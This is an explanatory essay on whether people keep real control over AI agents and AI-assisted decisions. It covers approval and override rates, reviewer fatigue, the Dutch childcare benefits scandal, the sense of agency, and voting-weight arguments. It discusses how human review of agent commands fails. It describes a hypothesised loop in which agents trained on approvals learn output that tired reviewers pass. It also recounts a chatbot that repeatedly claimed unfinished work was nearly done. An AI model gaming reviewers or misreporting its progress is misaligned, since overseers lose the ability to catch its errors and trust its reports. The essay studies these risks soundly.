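An AI agent asks for approval far more often than a chatbot gives advice. Claude Code, for example, used to ask by default before running many of its commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these requests but rejected 39 per cent of the whole plans Claude presented for approval.

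As with any override rate, the 97 per cent alone can't show whether users were paying attention. To test that, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The automated check that Anthropic has since made the default for many users blocked 937 (89 per cent) of the same commands.

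The testers would have added little to the automated check, since they refused only six commands that it had let through. If every command had needed approval from both a tester and the check, the share blocked would have risen from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. A tester's refusal would have been pivotal, in the sense used earlier for voting, in six cases out of 1,053.

Anthropic published these figures to justify a change to its own product. The test probably understates how well people review commands, because the testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose. Anthropic also doesn't say how many harmless commands the automated check blocked in this test, and a check that blocked everything would score 100 per cent. Still, the human reviewers scored so low that even a much more careful group of programmers could miss most dangerous commands.

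Many users have stopped reviewing individual commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62 per cent of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about certain commands. Experience seems to encourage this. An earlier Anthropic study, which CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community* summarises, found that new users let the agent approve everything in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 per cent. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, stepping in when something seemed unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. A programmer who watches for trouble may control the result better than one who clicks "approve" two hundred times, so users who review few individual commands do not necessarily have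 little control.

### Do agents wear out the people who oversee them?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem lies in how companies build agents, not only in careless users. Companies assume a person will catch an agent's mistakes, but they build agents in a way that makes that person less able to do so.

Mitchell and colleagues start by pointing out that the user wants the agent to finish her task but is also supposed to be suspicious of it. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can read them, then interrupts her with requests for approval. She gets tired and relies on shortcuts. Because the agent does the work, she also gets less practice in the skills she needs to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: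 the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when it fails.

If a company treats approvals as a sign of good work and trains the next version of its agent on them, the agent may learn to produce whatever tired reviewers approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Its mistakes would then be even harder to see, so reviewers would approve more of them and distort the next round of training too.

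*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper without new data, and its evidence is much better for some of these steps than for others. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they took shortcuts. Some, for example, treated passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same large technology company as the interviewers. Interviews like these can show that people take shortcuts, but not how many mistakes get through as a result.

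Anthropic's test offers some evidence that people tire within a session. Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start.

Testing the broader claim, that overseeing agents makes people worse at it over months or years, would require comparing those people with similar people who don't oversee agents. Much of the research that Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns other uses of AI, such as writing essays. The training loop is a hypothesis, which they call "potential". They cite evidence that people prefer and trust chatbots that agree with them, so a company that trained on approval could plausibly make the problem worse. But they give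 no example of an agent that became harder to oversee because of such training.

More encouragingly, Dhanorkar and colleagues also found that developers did much of their overseeing before the agent ran, by setting limits and working out a plan with it. This fits the high rejection rate for plans. A plan is shorter than the work that follows from it, and the user reviews it while she still remembers what she wanted. But even a careful review gives her little protection if the agent departs from the plan.

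Mitchell and colleagues anticipate the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions for that person to authorise, often in the middle of a long sequence. The growing number of interruptions suggests that people are adapting anyway, but it doesn't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

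### When reviewers do catch errors

In some experiments, people reviewed actions much better than in Anthropic's. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant for a day of emails, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to approve or reject every action approved 94.1 per cent of the necessary ones but only 40.3 per cent of those that went beyond the task. Nearly a third of these excess approvals were for a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people might not mind. Without that call, the approval rate for actions beyond the task was 32.4 per cent.

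| Study | What people reviewed | How common bad cases were | Bad cases refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commands during a coding task | One per session | 13.6% |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | Answers from a chatbot they had consulted | About half | 20.2% |
| Shaw and Nave, with pay and feedback | The same | About half | 42.3% |
| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, conventional prompt | Requests from an agent | Half | 45.0% |
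| Yan, approving every action | Everyday actions in plain language | 7 of 18 | 59.7% |
| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, fullest display | Requests from an agent | Half | 75.8% |

These studies differ in too many ways to rank fairly, but the differences suggest why their results vary so much. Yan's participants read descriptions such as "Read recent bank transactions", while Anthropic's testers read programming commands. Yan's participants only had to supervise, whereas the testers were also working on a coding task. Bad cases were common in every study except Anthropic's, and someone who finds a problem in every second or third request has good reason to keep looking. Like Anthropic's testers, real approvers usually have to spot one bad request among many harmless ones.

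People also may choose to keep the final say and still approve most out-of-scope actions. In another part of Yan's experiment, 35 people wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money, and could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but approved 66.8 per cent of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. This rate is not strictly comparable with that of the people who were asked to approve every action, because the two groups saw different mixes of requests.

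A low override rate can also be a sensible response to good advice. Suppose that the foundation's AI system correctly judges whether a contract is sound 95 per cent of the time, that the ecologist alone would be right 80 per cent of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. They disagree about 23 per cent of contracts:

- the system is right and she is wrong: 0.95 × 0.20 = 19 per cent
- she is right and the system is wrong: 0.05 × 0.80 = 4 per cent

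When they disagree, the system is therefore right about 83 per cent of the time. If she overrode it whenever she disagreed, she would lower the foundation's accuracy from 95 to 80 per cent. She does better by deferring, unless she can tell the 4 per cent of cases where she is right from the 19 per cent where the system is. To do that, she needs information the system lacks, for instance that an applicant's treasurer resigned last week.

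Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more accurate system may be the best policy. Judging by their first experiment, access to the chatbot would raise people's average score as long as it was right more than about 36 per cent of the time. Deferring becomes dangerous when the approver can't tell that the system has become less reliable, or when others assume that her signature means she has checked.

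### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Reviewers in a public authority have less freedom than participants in an experiment, because law and policy limit how they can act on their doubts. The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefits to parents in advance and checked some of the claims. From 2013, it used a risk model to score applications, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores by hand before the authority accused any applicant.

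*Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) examined this review and found that officials received no information about why the model had given an application a high score. The model treated a lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of higher risk, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. An official who opened a file knew that the model had given the family a high risk score, but not that their nationality might have contributed to it, so she could not discount its effect.

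She could still ask for documents and judge whether they were in order, so a finding of fraud did not rest on the model alone. She had much less say over the repayment. Because the tax authority applied the law on an all-or-nothing basis, parents who could not account for a small part of their childcare costs could have to repay the whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. The Netherlands' highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. The parliamentary inquiry report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020) criticised lawmakers and the courts as well as the tax authority.

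Some families also came under suspicion without the model being involved. In one well-known case, officials suspected a childminding agency and therefore stopped the benefits of a few hundred families that used it.

The model influenced whom officials investigated, while the law and the tax authority's policy largely determined how much an investigation could hurt. If officials had picked files at random, non-citizens would have faced fewer unfair checks, but a missing receipt could still have ruined any family under investigation. If the law had let officials reclaim only the part in dispute, the model would still have discriminated, but its mistakes would have cost families far less. A reviewer with a full explanation of every score could have corrected some of the unfair selection but done very little about the harm an investigation could cause.

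### Who takes the blame

Someone who signs without much control may still have to answer for the result. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this position the *moral crumple zone* in a 2019 paper quoted by The Straits Times. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails as a whole, the nearest human may bear the moral and legal responsibility, whether or not anybody intended it. This protects the system and the organisation behind it rather than the person.

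A foundation could unintentionally leave someone to take the blame for a decision she didn't control. Suppose its AI agent changes the bank details for a payment after reading a fraudulent email, and the chair, an ecologist, approves the payment on a screen that doesn't show the change. The record will contain her name, the time and the word "approved". The software supplier and the director who chose the software and set the deadline can both use that record to blame her. If the foundation replaces her with a more careful chair, the new chair still won't be able to see such a change on the approval screen.

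The Dutch case only partly fits the idea. The officials who reviewed the files were the people closest to the model, but the families suffered first, because the authority treated them as fraudsters. The government resigned in January 2021. Blame can evidently reach senior people as well as junior staff when a parliament investigates, although in this case that took years.

Not every approver is in a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for an outcome she had little control over. In the Starbucks Korea campaign, someone who approved an earlier version could hardly have objected to a slogan that a colleague added later. But an approver who didn't open the attachments, despite having enough time and the power to say no, could have exercised more control than she did.

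## Do people notice when they lose control?

An approver who has lost control of a decision can slow down, complain or refuse to sign, but only if she notices. Her sense of agency would be a useful warning if it weakened whenever her influence did. Psychologists have studied this feeling for decades, mostly by having people press buttons. In their experiments, people are fairly good at noticing when a machine openly takes over part of a task, but much worse at noticing when something has steered their choice.

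### Where the feeling comes from

*Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (Kong, 2026) reviews one explanation of how people sense control, the *comparator model*. In this model, when a person flips a light switch, her brain predicts what she will see and feel, then compares the prediction with what happens. A match produces a feeling of control, and a mismatch weakens it. *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026) describes an experiment in which people moved one hand while robotic arms passed the movement on to their other palm. The touch felt more intense the more its timing or position differed from the movement. The brain seems to dampen sensations it has predicted, which may be why people find it hard to tickle themselves.

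Wegner, the psychologist who told the story of the Eiffel Tower lights, put more weight on what people conclude afterwards. He and Wheatley found that people are more likely to believe they caused something if they thought of it beforehand, if the result fits the thought and if no other cause stands out. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* describes another of Wegner's experiments, in which each participant wore a smock and kept their arms at their sides while an experimenter stood behind them and put his or her own arms through the sleeves. Participants reported some control over the experimenter's arms, particularly if they heard an instruction before each movement. Because they had not moved, the feeling could not have come from predictions about their own movements.

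Many researchers now think the brain combines both kinds of evidence. For a grant award, it must rely almost entirely on inference, because the ecologist raises her hand in May and doesn't see the wetland until the following year. She had thought about the project, voted for it and seen it win, so Wegner's first two conditions hold. The AI system's ranking is another possible cause, but she can easily overlook it if she also likes the project.

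Winning votes may mislead her further. Toida cites experiments in which telling people that they had succeeded or failed changed how much agency they felt over nearly identical actions. As calculated earlier, members who nearly always follow an AI system's recommendation win more votes than members who flip coins, but they are pivotal far less often. If success has the same effect in committees as in the laboratory, members could feel more influential as they lose influence. But success might not have that effect when an AI system contributes to it, since in one experiment a great deal of computer assistance lowered people's sense of agency even though it helped them reach their goals.

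### Ratings and clocks

Psychologists can measure the sense of agency by asking people to rate how much they caused something. But people give these ratings after the event, when they already know the result and may have a view about what they ought to feel, so psychologists have looked for a measure that doesn't involve asking about control.

The most common is *intentional binding*, the tendency to judge an action and its effect as closer together in time when one has acted oneself. Tanaka (2024), in *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling*, measured it in 76 people with a clock on a screen. They pressed a key, which caused a tone up to half a second later, and reported where the clock hand had been at the moment of the press or the tone. In other trials, the press or the tone occurred alone. Binding is the sum of two shifts:

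binding = (*K*₁ − *K*₀) + (*T*₀ − *T*₁)

Here *K* is the average error in timing the keypress and *T* the average error in timing the tone. Positive errors mean the reports are too late. The subscript 0 means the event happened alone, and 1 means the press caused the tone. Suppose a person reports a lone keypress 10 milliseconds early and a lone tone 15 milliseconds late. When the press causes the tone, she reports the press 15 milliseconds late and the tone 30 milliseconds early. The reported press has moved 25 milliseconds toward the tone, and the reported tone has moved 45 milliseconds toward the press, so her binding is 70 milliseconds.

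When researchers used a magnetic pulse to the brain to make people move involuntarily, the movement and the tone seemed further apart in time, which at first suggested that binding was specific to intentional action. But *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* reports that mechanical causes produce binding too. According to PsyPost's *causation warps our perception of time*, the researcher, Buehner, had people predict when a flash would appear. Both those who caused the flash themselves and those who watched a machine cause it expected it earlier than a baseline group did, with no significant difference between the two.

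Tanaka tested an explanation that doesn't require intention. When people believe one event caused another, they expect a short gap between them, and their estimates of when each happened shift toward that expectation. Models built on this idea generally fitted people's estimates better than the alternatives. But all the keypresses in the experiment were voluntary, so Tanaka couldn't tell whether intention has an additional effect.

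Intention may strengthen temporal binding a little. *The developmental profile of temporal binding* notes that some studies of adults found stronger binding for people's own actions than for actions they watched, while others found no difference. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* concludes that where intention had an effect, it was rather small. Weaker binding is therefore better evidence that someone perceives a looser link between two events than that they feel less in control. Binding also depends on the outcome, and in *It's Not My Fault* it was weaker when people's actions had negative consequences.

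### When a machine openly takes over

*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012), an early experiment on automation, used both ratings and binding. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none of them expert at flying, supervised a simulated aircraft that had to change heading when another aircraft appeared in its path. The system always detected the conflict, but the researchers varied how the person and the system divided the remaining work.

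| Level of automation | Chooses the new heading | Enters it | Presses the button to carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None after detection | Person | Person | Person |
| Decision | System | Person | Person |
| Decision and entry | System | System | Person |
| Full | System | System | System |

The participants then received a message saying whether they had avoided the conflict. It came 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the command, and they estimated the delay. After nine trials at each level of automation, they also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. Each step up in automation lengthened the estimates, which indicates weaker binding, and lowered the ratings.

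At three of the four levels, the participant's last act was to press the same button. But the press felt less like the cause of the manoeuvre when the system had chosen the heading, and even less so when the system had also entered it. An ecologist who only signs a contract that an AI agent has prepared is in the same position as participants in the third row, and based on this evidence she would probably feel that she had less control.

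The sample was only thirteen people, and the binding results are harder to interpret than the ratings. Under full automation, people timed the delay from a light and a sound because they had no button to press. At the lower levels they had more to do, which might have affected their sense of time. At the shortest delay, automation made no significant difference. Berberian and colleagues report an average correlation of −0.84 between the time estimates and the ratings, but they calculated each person's correlation from only four points. Any two measures that change steadily with automation would correlate strongly across four levels. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* offers another interpretation, consistent with Buehner's results, that automation may have weakened people's perception that the action had caused its effect.

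People's ratings of their control followed their actual share of the work. But Berberian's participants could see exactly which steps the system had taken over, whereas a committee that reads ten AI-written summaries sees only what the system produced. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* discusses a proposal that losing the feeling of control is one reason operators struggle to take over when an automated system fails.

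AI advice also affects an earlier part of the process than an autopilot's button does. Kong separates agency over the decision ("I chose this"), the action ("I moved my hand") and the outcome ("I made this happen"). Kong predicts that people who adopt an AI system's suggestion will feel less agency over the decision but just as much over the outcome, and proposes an experiment to test this but reports no results. In Chen's description game, players with more AI partners were somewhat more likely to say that AI had led the group, but the evidence was weak.

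### Feeling in control with little control

Magicians have long known how to influence people's choices while leaving them feeling that they chose for themselves. In *forcing*, a magician seems to offer a spectator a free choice of card but guides her to a particular one. Toida cites experiments in which people still felt they had chosen freely under several forcing techniques.

Toida argues that intentional binding is the wrong tool for studying forcing, because it concerns the link between an action and its effect, while forcing affects the link between a person and her choice. The spectator really does pick up the card, so the action seems normal to her. A committee's vote can be influenced in a similar way, since the members really do choose the winner, but from a list that somebody or something else has made. Toida's account is theoretical, and a magician usually wants one particular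 card, whereas a filter may not favour any particular option. Even so, committee members would find it about as hard as the spectator does to detect the influence from how the choice felt.

People might notice if they had very few options. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which people felt the strongest sense of agency when they had the most alternatives and the weakest when they had only one. But ten finalists are more than enough to make a choice feel open, even if the system has removed 190 other applications.

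Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people were more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Suppose the foundation lets the committee change any project's score by up to two points out of 100. If the leading project is five points ahead, the members can take two points from it and give two to the runner-up, and the leading project will still win by one. They can change the winner only when the gap is smaller than four points, so they could make the largest changes allowed every year and never affect an award.

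This is only indirect evidence about the sense of agency, because people can accept an algorithm without feeling in control of it. It also doesn't show that people were fooled, since a small correction may be enough if a forecast is usually good.

Conversations with chatbots offer evidence from ordinary life. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations mentioned earlier. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic, Claude's developer. The researchers define a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, her value judgements less her own or her actions less true to her values. A chatbot would disempower a member of the committee if it wrongly convinced her that the wetland had dried up, or if it wrote a letter that didn't reflect what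 she cared about and she sent it to an applicant.

A transcript seldom reveals a person's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. Another Claude model rated each conversation from "none" to "severe".

| What the researchers looked for | How often they found it |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300 |
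| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against her own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | Under 1% |

In the third row, people had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and then regretted it. Some wrote "it wasn't me", which is a clear report of lost agency. Most people in the second row expressed no regret and went on believing what Claude had confirmed. The counts are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may never return to the chat to say so. They are also imprecise. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but one level is a large difference on a four-level scale.

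Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share of thumbs up was higher than average for conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and for those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. It was well below average for conversations in which users appeared to have acted against their values.

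The contrast between the last two results comes partly from the method. The researchers recognised distorted actions largely by expressions of regret, and a person who has just written that she regrets a message is unlikely to give a thumbs up. The higher ratings for *potential* disempowerment are more informative, although a thumbs up shows only that someone was pleased, and she may not have felt in control. We also don't know how she would have rated a different answer to the same question.

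If companies train models on such ratings, they could make the problem worse, much as Mitchell and colleagues fear for agents trained on approvals. Sharma and colleagues tested one part of this. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, then used a model of human preferences to select among them. The share of disempowering answers barely changed, so the preference model neither clearly rewarded them nor discouraged them.

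### Do AI users feel more capable?

People who use chatbots every day often say they have gained agency. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore through video diaries, observation and interviews at home or at work. Google funded the research. The researchers used "agency" to mean a broad feeling of being able to shape one's life rather than control over a single action.

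Participants kept using AI even after serious errors if they felt it made them more capable overall. Rhonda (a pseudonym), an American business owner, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly said the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the slides herself. She kept using it, partly because she credited it with helping her leave a religious cult. People whose lives were unstable tended to report the largest gains, while one young man who already felt in charge of his life reported none.

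Some of these gains were surely real. A man who photographed a broken door learned the name of the part he needed, and a flight attendant became a DJ with AI's help. But the interviews can't show what people would have achieved without a chatbot, and Beacock and colleagues warn that some gains may be illusory or short-lived. They also recruited only daily users, so they may well have missed people who stopped using a chatbot because it left them feeling helpless.

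The participants did not think that AI had made them more powerful in every way. Several worried about losing skills, and few felt more able to influence government, the labour market or AI itself. A person can evidently feel that she has gained individual agency but not collective agency. An ecologist is in roughly this position if she finds it easier to write her comments on the finalists but has no say in how the system selects them.

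### Having control without feeling it

The opposite mismatch occurs when someone's choice makes a difference but doesn't feel as if it does. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* describes an experiment that comes close to this, although its computer followed a simple script rather than using AI. The researchers analysed data from 47 people who played a game in which a ghost moved left or right to win or lose points. In some rounds, players pressed an arrow key, a synthetic voice repeated the direction, and the ghost moved that way. In others, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random.

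Players using the arrow keys moved toward the points 99 per cent of the time, so their control was real. Players showed binding between the keypress and the voice, but not between the voice and the ghost's movement, whichever key they used. When asked directly, however, they mostly said they had caused the movement if they had chosen its direction, and mostly denied it if the computer had chosen at random.

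It is less clear that the players lacked a *feeling* of control. The second interval began with the computer's voice, so the experiment did not test binding between a player's own keypress and the ghost's movement. The result also does not fit easily with the view that binding reflects only perceived causation, since the voice appeared to make the ghost move. However, players may have heard the voice as announcing the movement rather than causing it.

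People may also leave real control unused. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) based an experiment on Newcomb's problem, a philosophical puzzle about rational choice. Participants could take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and was otherwise empty. Participants knew that the contents were already fixed.

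| | AI predicted "only B" | AI predicted "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Takes only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $4 | $1 |

Taking both boxes pays a dollar more than taking one, whatever the boxes contain. Yet 41 of 100 people gave up the dollar when they wrongly believed an AI system had predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had filled the box. In a larger study, the shares were 42 to 45 per cent with a supposed AI prediction and about 15 per cent with a random device.

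Some philosophers would defend leaving the dollar, because if the system is good at predicting people, taking only Box B is a sign that the box is full. If the prediction is right with probability *p*, a person can expect 3*p* dollars from Box B alone and *p* + 4(1 − *p*) from both, so this argument favours taking one box only if *p* is above two thirds. Participants put the AI's accuracy at about 62 per cent on average, and those who took one box had similar beliefs to those who took both. At that accuracy, taking both boxes is the better choice even by the philosophers' argument. Some participants may have thought the system was more accurate than the average suggests, and people who liked taking risks were more likely to leave the dollar.

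People only partly corrected this with experience. When the AI predicted "both" in all five rounds, anyone who took only Box B got nothing, but 30.6 per cent still did so in the last round. In imagined situations such as a job interview, predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect than predictions by AI.

Naito and Shirado did not ask people how much control they felt, so the experiment shows that people left control unused, not that they didn't feel they had it. In a committee, both could easily happen at once. If the ecologist believes the system can already predict which project will win, she may not bother to argue for another one, even in a year when two colleagues would have joined her.

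### What the foundation could learn by asking

People's own reports are the most direct evidence available for the phenomenological concern. If all five members say that the awards no longer feel like theirs, they have lost something they may value, whatever the voting records show. Members can also report practical problems they can see, such as a payment screen without bank details or a deadline that leaves no time to read.

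When people say they still have control, their answer is weaker evidence than when they say they have lost it. If the members rate their control at eight out of ten both before and after the foundation buys its filter, the filter may have changed nothing, or it may have removed every project they would have preferred. They would give the same rating in either case, because they never saw the removed projects.

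More specific questions would help. Toida distinguishes "I decided", "I could have chosen something else" and "I was not guided", and a committee member could sincerely agree with the first two but not the third. The foundation could also ask each member whether voting the other way would have changed the result, and check her answer against the votes.

To find out how well members notice influence, the foundation would have to compare their reports with a measured effect. Suppose it runs mock committees and randomly decides which of them see a recommendation for the wetland project. Without the recommendation, 40 of 100 members vote for the project. With it, 70 of 100 do, so the recommendation added about 30 votes. If only ten of those who saw it say that it changed their vote, then at least about 20 others were influenced without noticing or admitting it. The foundation would know roughly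 how many members this happened to, but not which ones.

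## Is it bad to lose control if the decisions get better?

The foundation could find out that its AI system settles nearly every award and still keep the system because the awards have improved. Suppose two projects reach the final each year and one would do more good. If each of the five members picks the better project 60 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote picks it 68.3 per cent of the time. Working alone, an AI system that is right 90 per cent of the time would give about 22 more grants in every 100 to the better project. If these projects protect villages from floods, members who insist on deciding for themselves keep their control by leaving villagers less safe.

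Giving the members a vote alongside the system would not improve matters. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, set out the voting rule that is most likely to find the better of two options. If a voter is right with probability *p*, her vote should have a weight proportional to the logarithm of her odds of being right:

*w* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

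The system's weight is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. Each member's weight is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, for a total of 2.03 across the five members. The system's answer therefore prevails even when all five disagree with it, and in those cases it is right 54 per cent of the time. A sixth member would raise the members' total to 2.43, enough to overrule the system if they all agreed, but accuracy would rise only from 90 to 90.1 per cent.

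People usually use mathematics of this kind to defend democracy. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) describes such results as the technical core of the argument that democracies tend to make good decisions. A group would need about 40 members, each right 60 per cent of the time, to match the AI system. Anyone who defends majority rule only because it is accurate must therefore prefer a more accurate machine.

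Giving up control might also make decisions fairer. Danaher criticizes government by algorithm in *The Threat of Algocracy*, but he takes this possibility seriously, citing Zarsky's argument that limiting officials' discretion can protect minorities from unconscious bias. He adds that programmers can build the same biases into software. The Dutch tax authority's risk model is an example. Still, an authority may find it easier to correct one model than the habits of a thousand officials.

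### What the calculation assumes

Shapley and Grofman's rule requires that the two options be equally likely to be right before anyone votes, that voters make independent mistakes and that somebody knows how accurate each voter is. It also assumes that there is a right answer and that everyone is trying to find it.

Small changes in accuracy can abruptly change how the best rule divides power. In one of Shapley and Grofman's examples, three people are right 55, 60 and 70 per cent of the time, and the best rule lets the third decide everything. If the first improves to 65 per cent, simple majority voting becomes the best rule. The five members of the committee could overrule the AI system when unanimous if each were right 60.8 per cent of the time instead of 60, or if the system were right less than 88.4 per cent of the time. The foundation would need around 1,300 past decisions with known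 right answers to tell with reasonable confidence whether the system is right 90 or 88.4 per cent of the time.

Little accuracy is at stake near the threshold. If the foundation let a unanimous committee overrule the system, accuracy would drop from 90 to about 89.9 per cent, a loss of one or two correct decisions in a thousand. The calculation supports giving the system most of the power, but it is only a very weak reason to deny the members a joint veto.

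Human members have a larger role if a group uses two AI systems that make independent mistakes. Shapley and Grofman describe a group where two people are right 90 per cent of the time and three are right 60 per cent of the time. The best rule is to follow the two experts when they agree and let the other three decide when they don't. The group is then right 92.7 per cent of the time, more often than either expert, and the three weaker members settle 18 per cent of the decisions. But if the experts were two copies of one model that always agreed, the other three would never decide anything. Human members who rely on an AI system's summaries may also share its mistakes, in which case their agreement with it is weak evidence that it is right.

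Disputes about values cause a more serious problem. Suppose that four members care most about flood protection and the ecologist cares most about wildlife. If the "right" project is the one that protects more homes, she might vote for it only 40 per cent of the time. Her weight is then ln(0.4/0.6), which is −0.41, so the rule counts her vote for a project as a reason to reject it. The formula treats her as a bad judge of flood defences, when she has a different goal. More data about her past votes would reinforce this mistake.

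There may be no right answer in such a dispute, and "accuracy" has no clear meaning until someone chooses an aim. Shapley and Grofman suggest that where no choice is correct in itself, the correct one could be whatever an infinitely large group would choose by majority vote. An AI system could then be very accurate by predicting public opinion. But under this definition every minority is wrong, so adopting it is a political decision about whose preferences count.

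The foundation could let committee members set the aims and have the AI system predict which project best serves those aims. This works well if the members can say in advance how many homes are worth one wetland. But many people discover what they think of such a trade-off only when they see an actual case, and the system may already have removed some of the cases that would have led them to consider it.

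### Does one vote ever matter?

Another argument for ceding control is that individuals already have very little of it in most collective decisions. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) estimated the chance that one American's vote would decide the 2008 presidential election. It multiplied the chance that the voter's state would be necessary for a win by the chance that the state would then be tied. The result was 1 in 60 million on average and about 1 in 10 million in the four states where a vote was most likely to matter. For the 2016 election, Gelman (2016) gave odds between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 5 million for several closely fought states, and dismissed the chance in states such as Maryland and Oklahoma.

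If one vote has a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding a presidential election, someone who voted in 15 of them would have about a one in four million chance of ever deciding one. She would give up very little individual influence if an AI system chose the president. The ecologist would lose far more, because as one of five independent voters under majority rule, she casts the deciding vote 37.5 per cent of the time.

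Even a tiny chance can be worth having when a decision affects many people. *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) presents a proof by Toby Ord. He assumes that the probability distribution over possible vote shares has a single peak and that the election is not a foregone conclusion. In an election without intermediate stages such as the American electoral college, the chance of deciding the result then can't be much lower than 1 in *n*, where *n* is the number of voters. If the better candidate would benefit each of *n* people by an amount *b*, the expected benefit of a vote for that candidate is roughly

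(1/*n*) × *n* × *b* = *b*

Whatever the size of the country, a vote is worth about as much to society as the better candidate is worth to one average citizen.

The objection also overlooks that voters control elections together. If an AI system replaced the electorate, the people as a whole would lose the entire choice, even though each person would lose only a negligible chance of deciding the result. One person's chance is therefore a poor measure of the loss.

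### What a group can control

Christian List and Philip Pettit offer a philosophical account of such shared control in their book *Group Agency* (2011). They argue that an organised group can be an agent with its own views, which aren't simply the views of most of its members. Suppose that the committee will fund a project only if the plan is sound and the team is capable:

| | Is the plan sound? | Is the team capable? | Fund it? |
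|---|---|---|---|
| One member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two members | Yes | No | No |
| Two members | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 3 to 2 | Yes, 3 to 2 | No, 4 to 1 |

If the committee members vote directly on the award, they reject the project even though a majority thinks it meets each condition. If they vote on the conditions and act on the results, they fund a project that four of the five members oppose. The committee can't follow the majority on every question and stay consistent, so it needs a procedure for forming a view as a group.

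The members of an ordinary committee can ask one another for reasons, reopen a decision and change the procedure. They can therefore control the group's decisions together even when most of them dislike a particular result. So even if a committee can reasonably fund a project that four members oppose, it doesn't follow that an AI system can reasonably do so, since people may not have the same control over its decisions.

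Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, give the example of a ship's crew in a storm. A sailor hauling a rope may not know the whole plan, but she knows that the crew is making for harbour and that the captain can explain why her rope matters. When she defers to him, she still takes part in what the crew is doing. Zhang and Varshney argue that people cannot defer to an AI system in this way, because it is not conscious and cannot share an aim with them.

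That claim depends on a disputed view of machines. Even a conscious captain might leave the sailor with little control, since he could refuse to explain the plan and lock the crew below deck. Her control depends at least as much on whether the crew can question him and, as a last resort, replace him.

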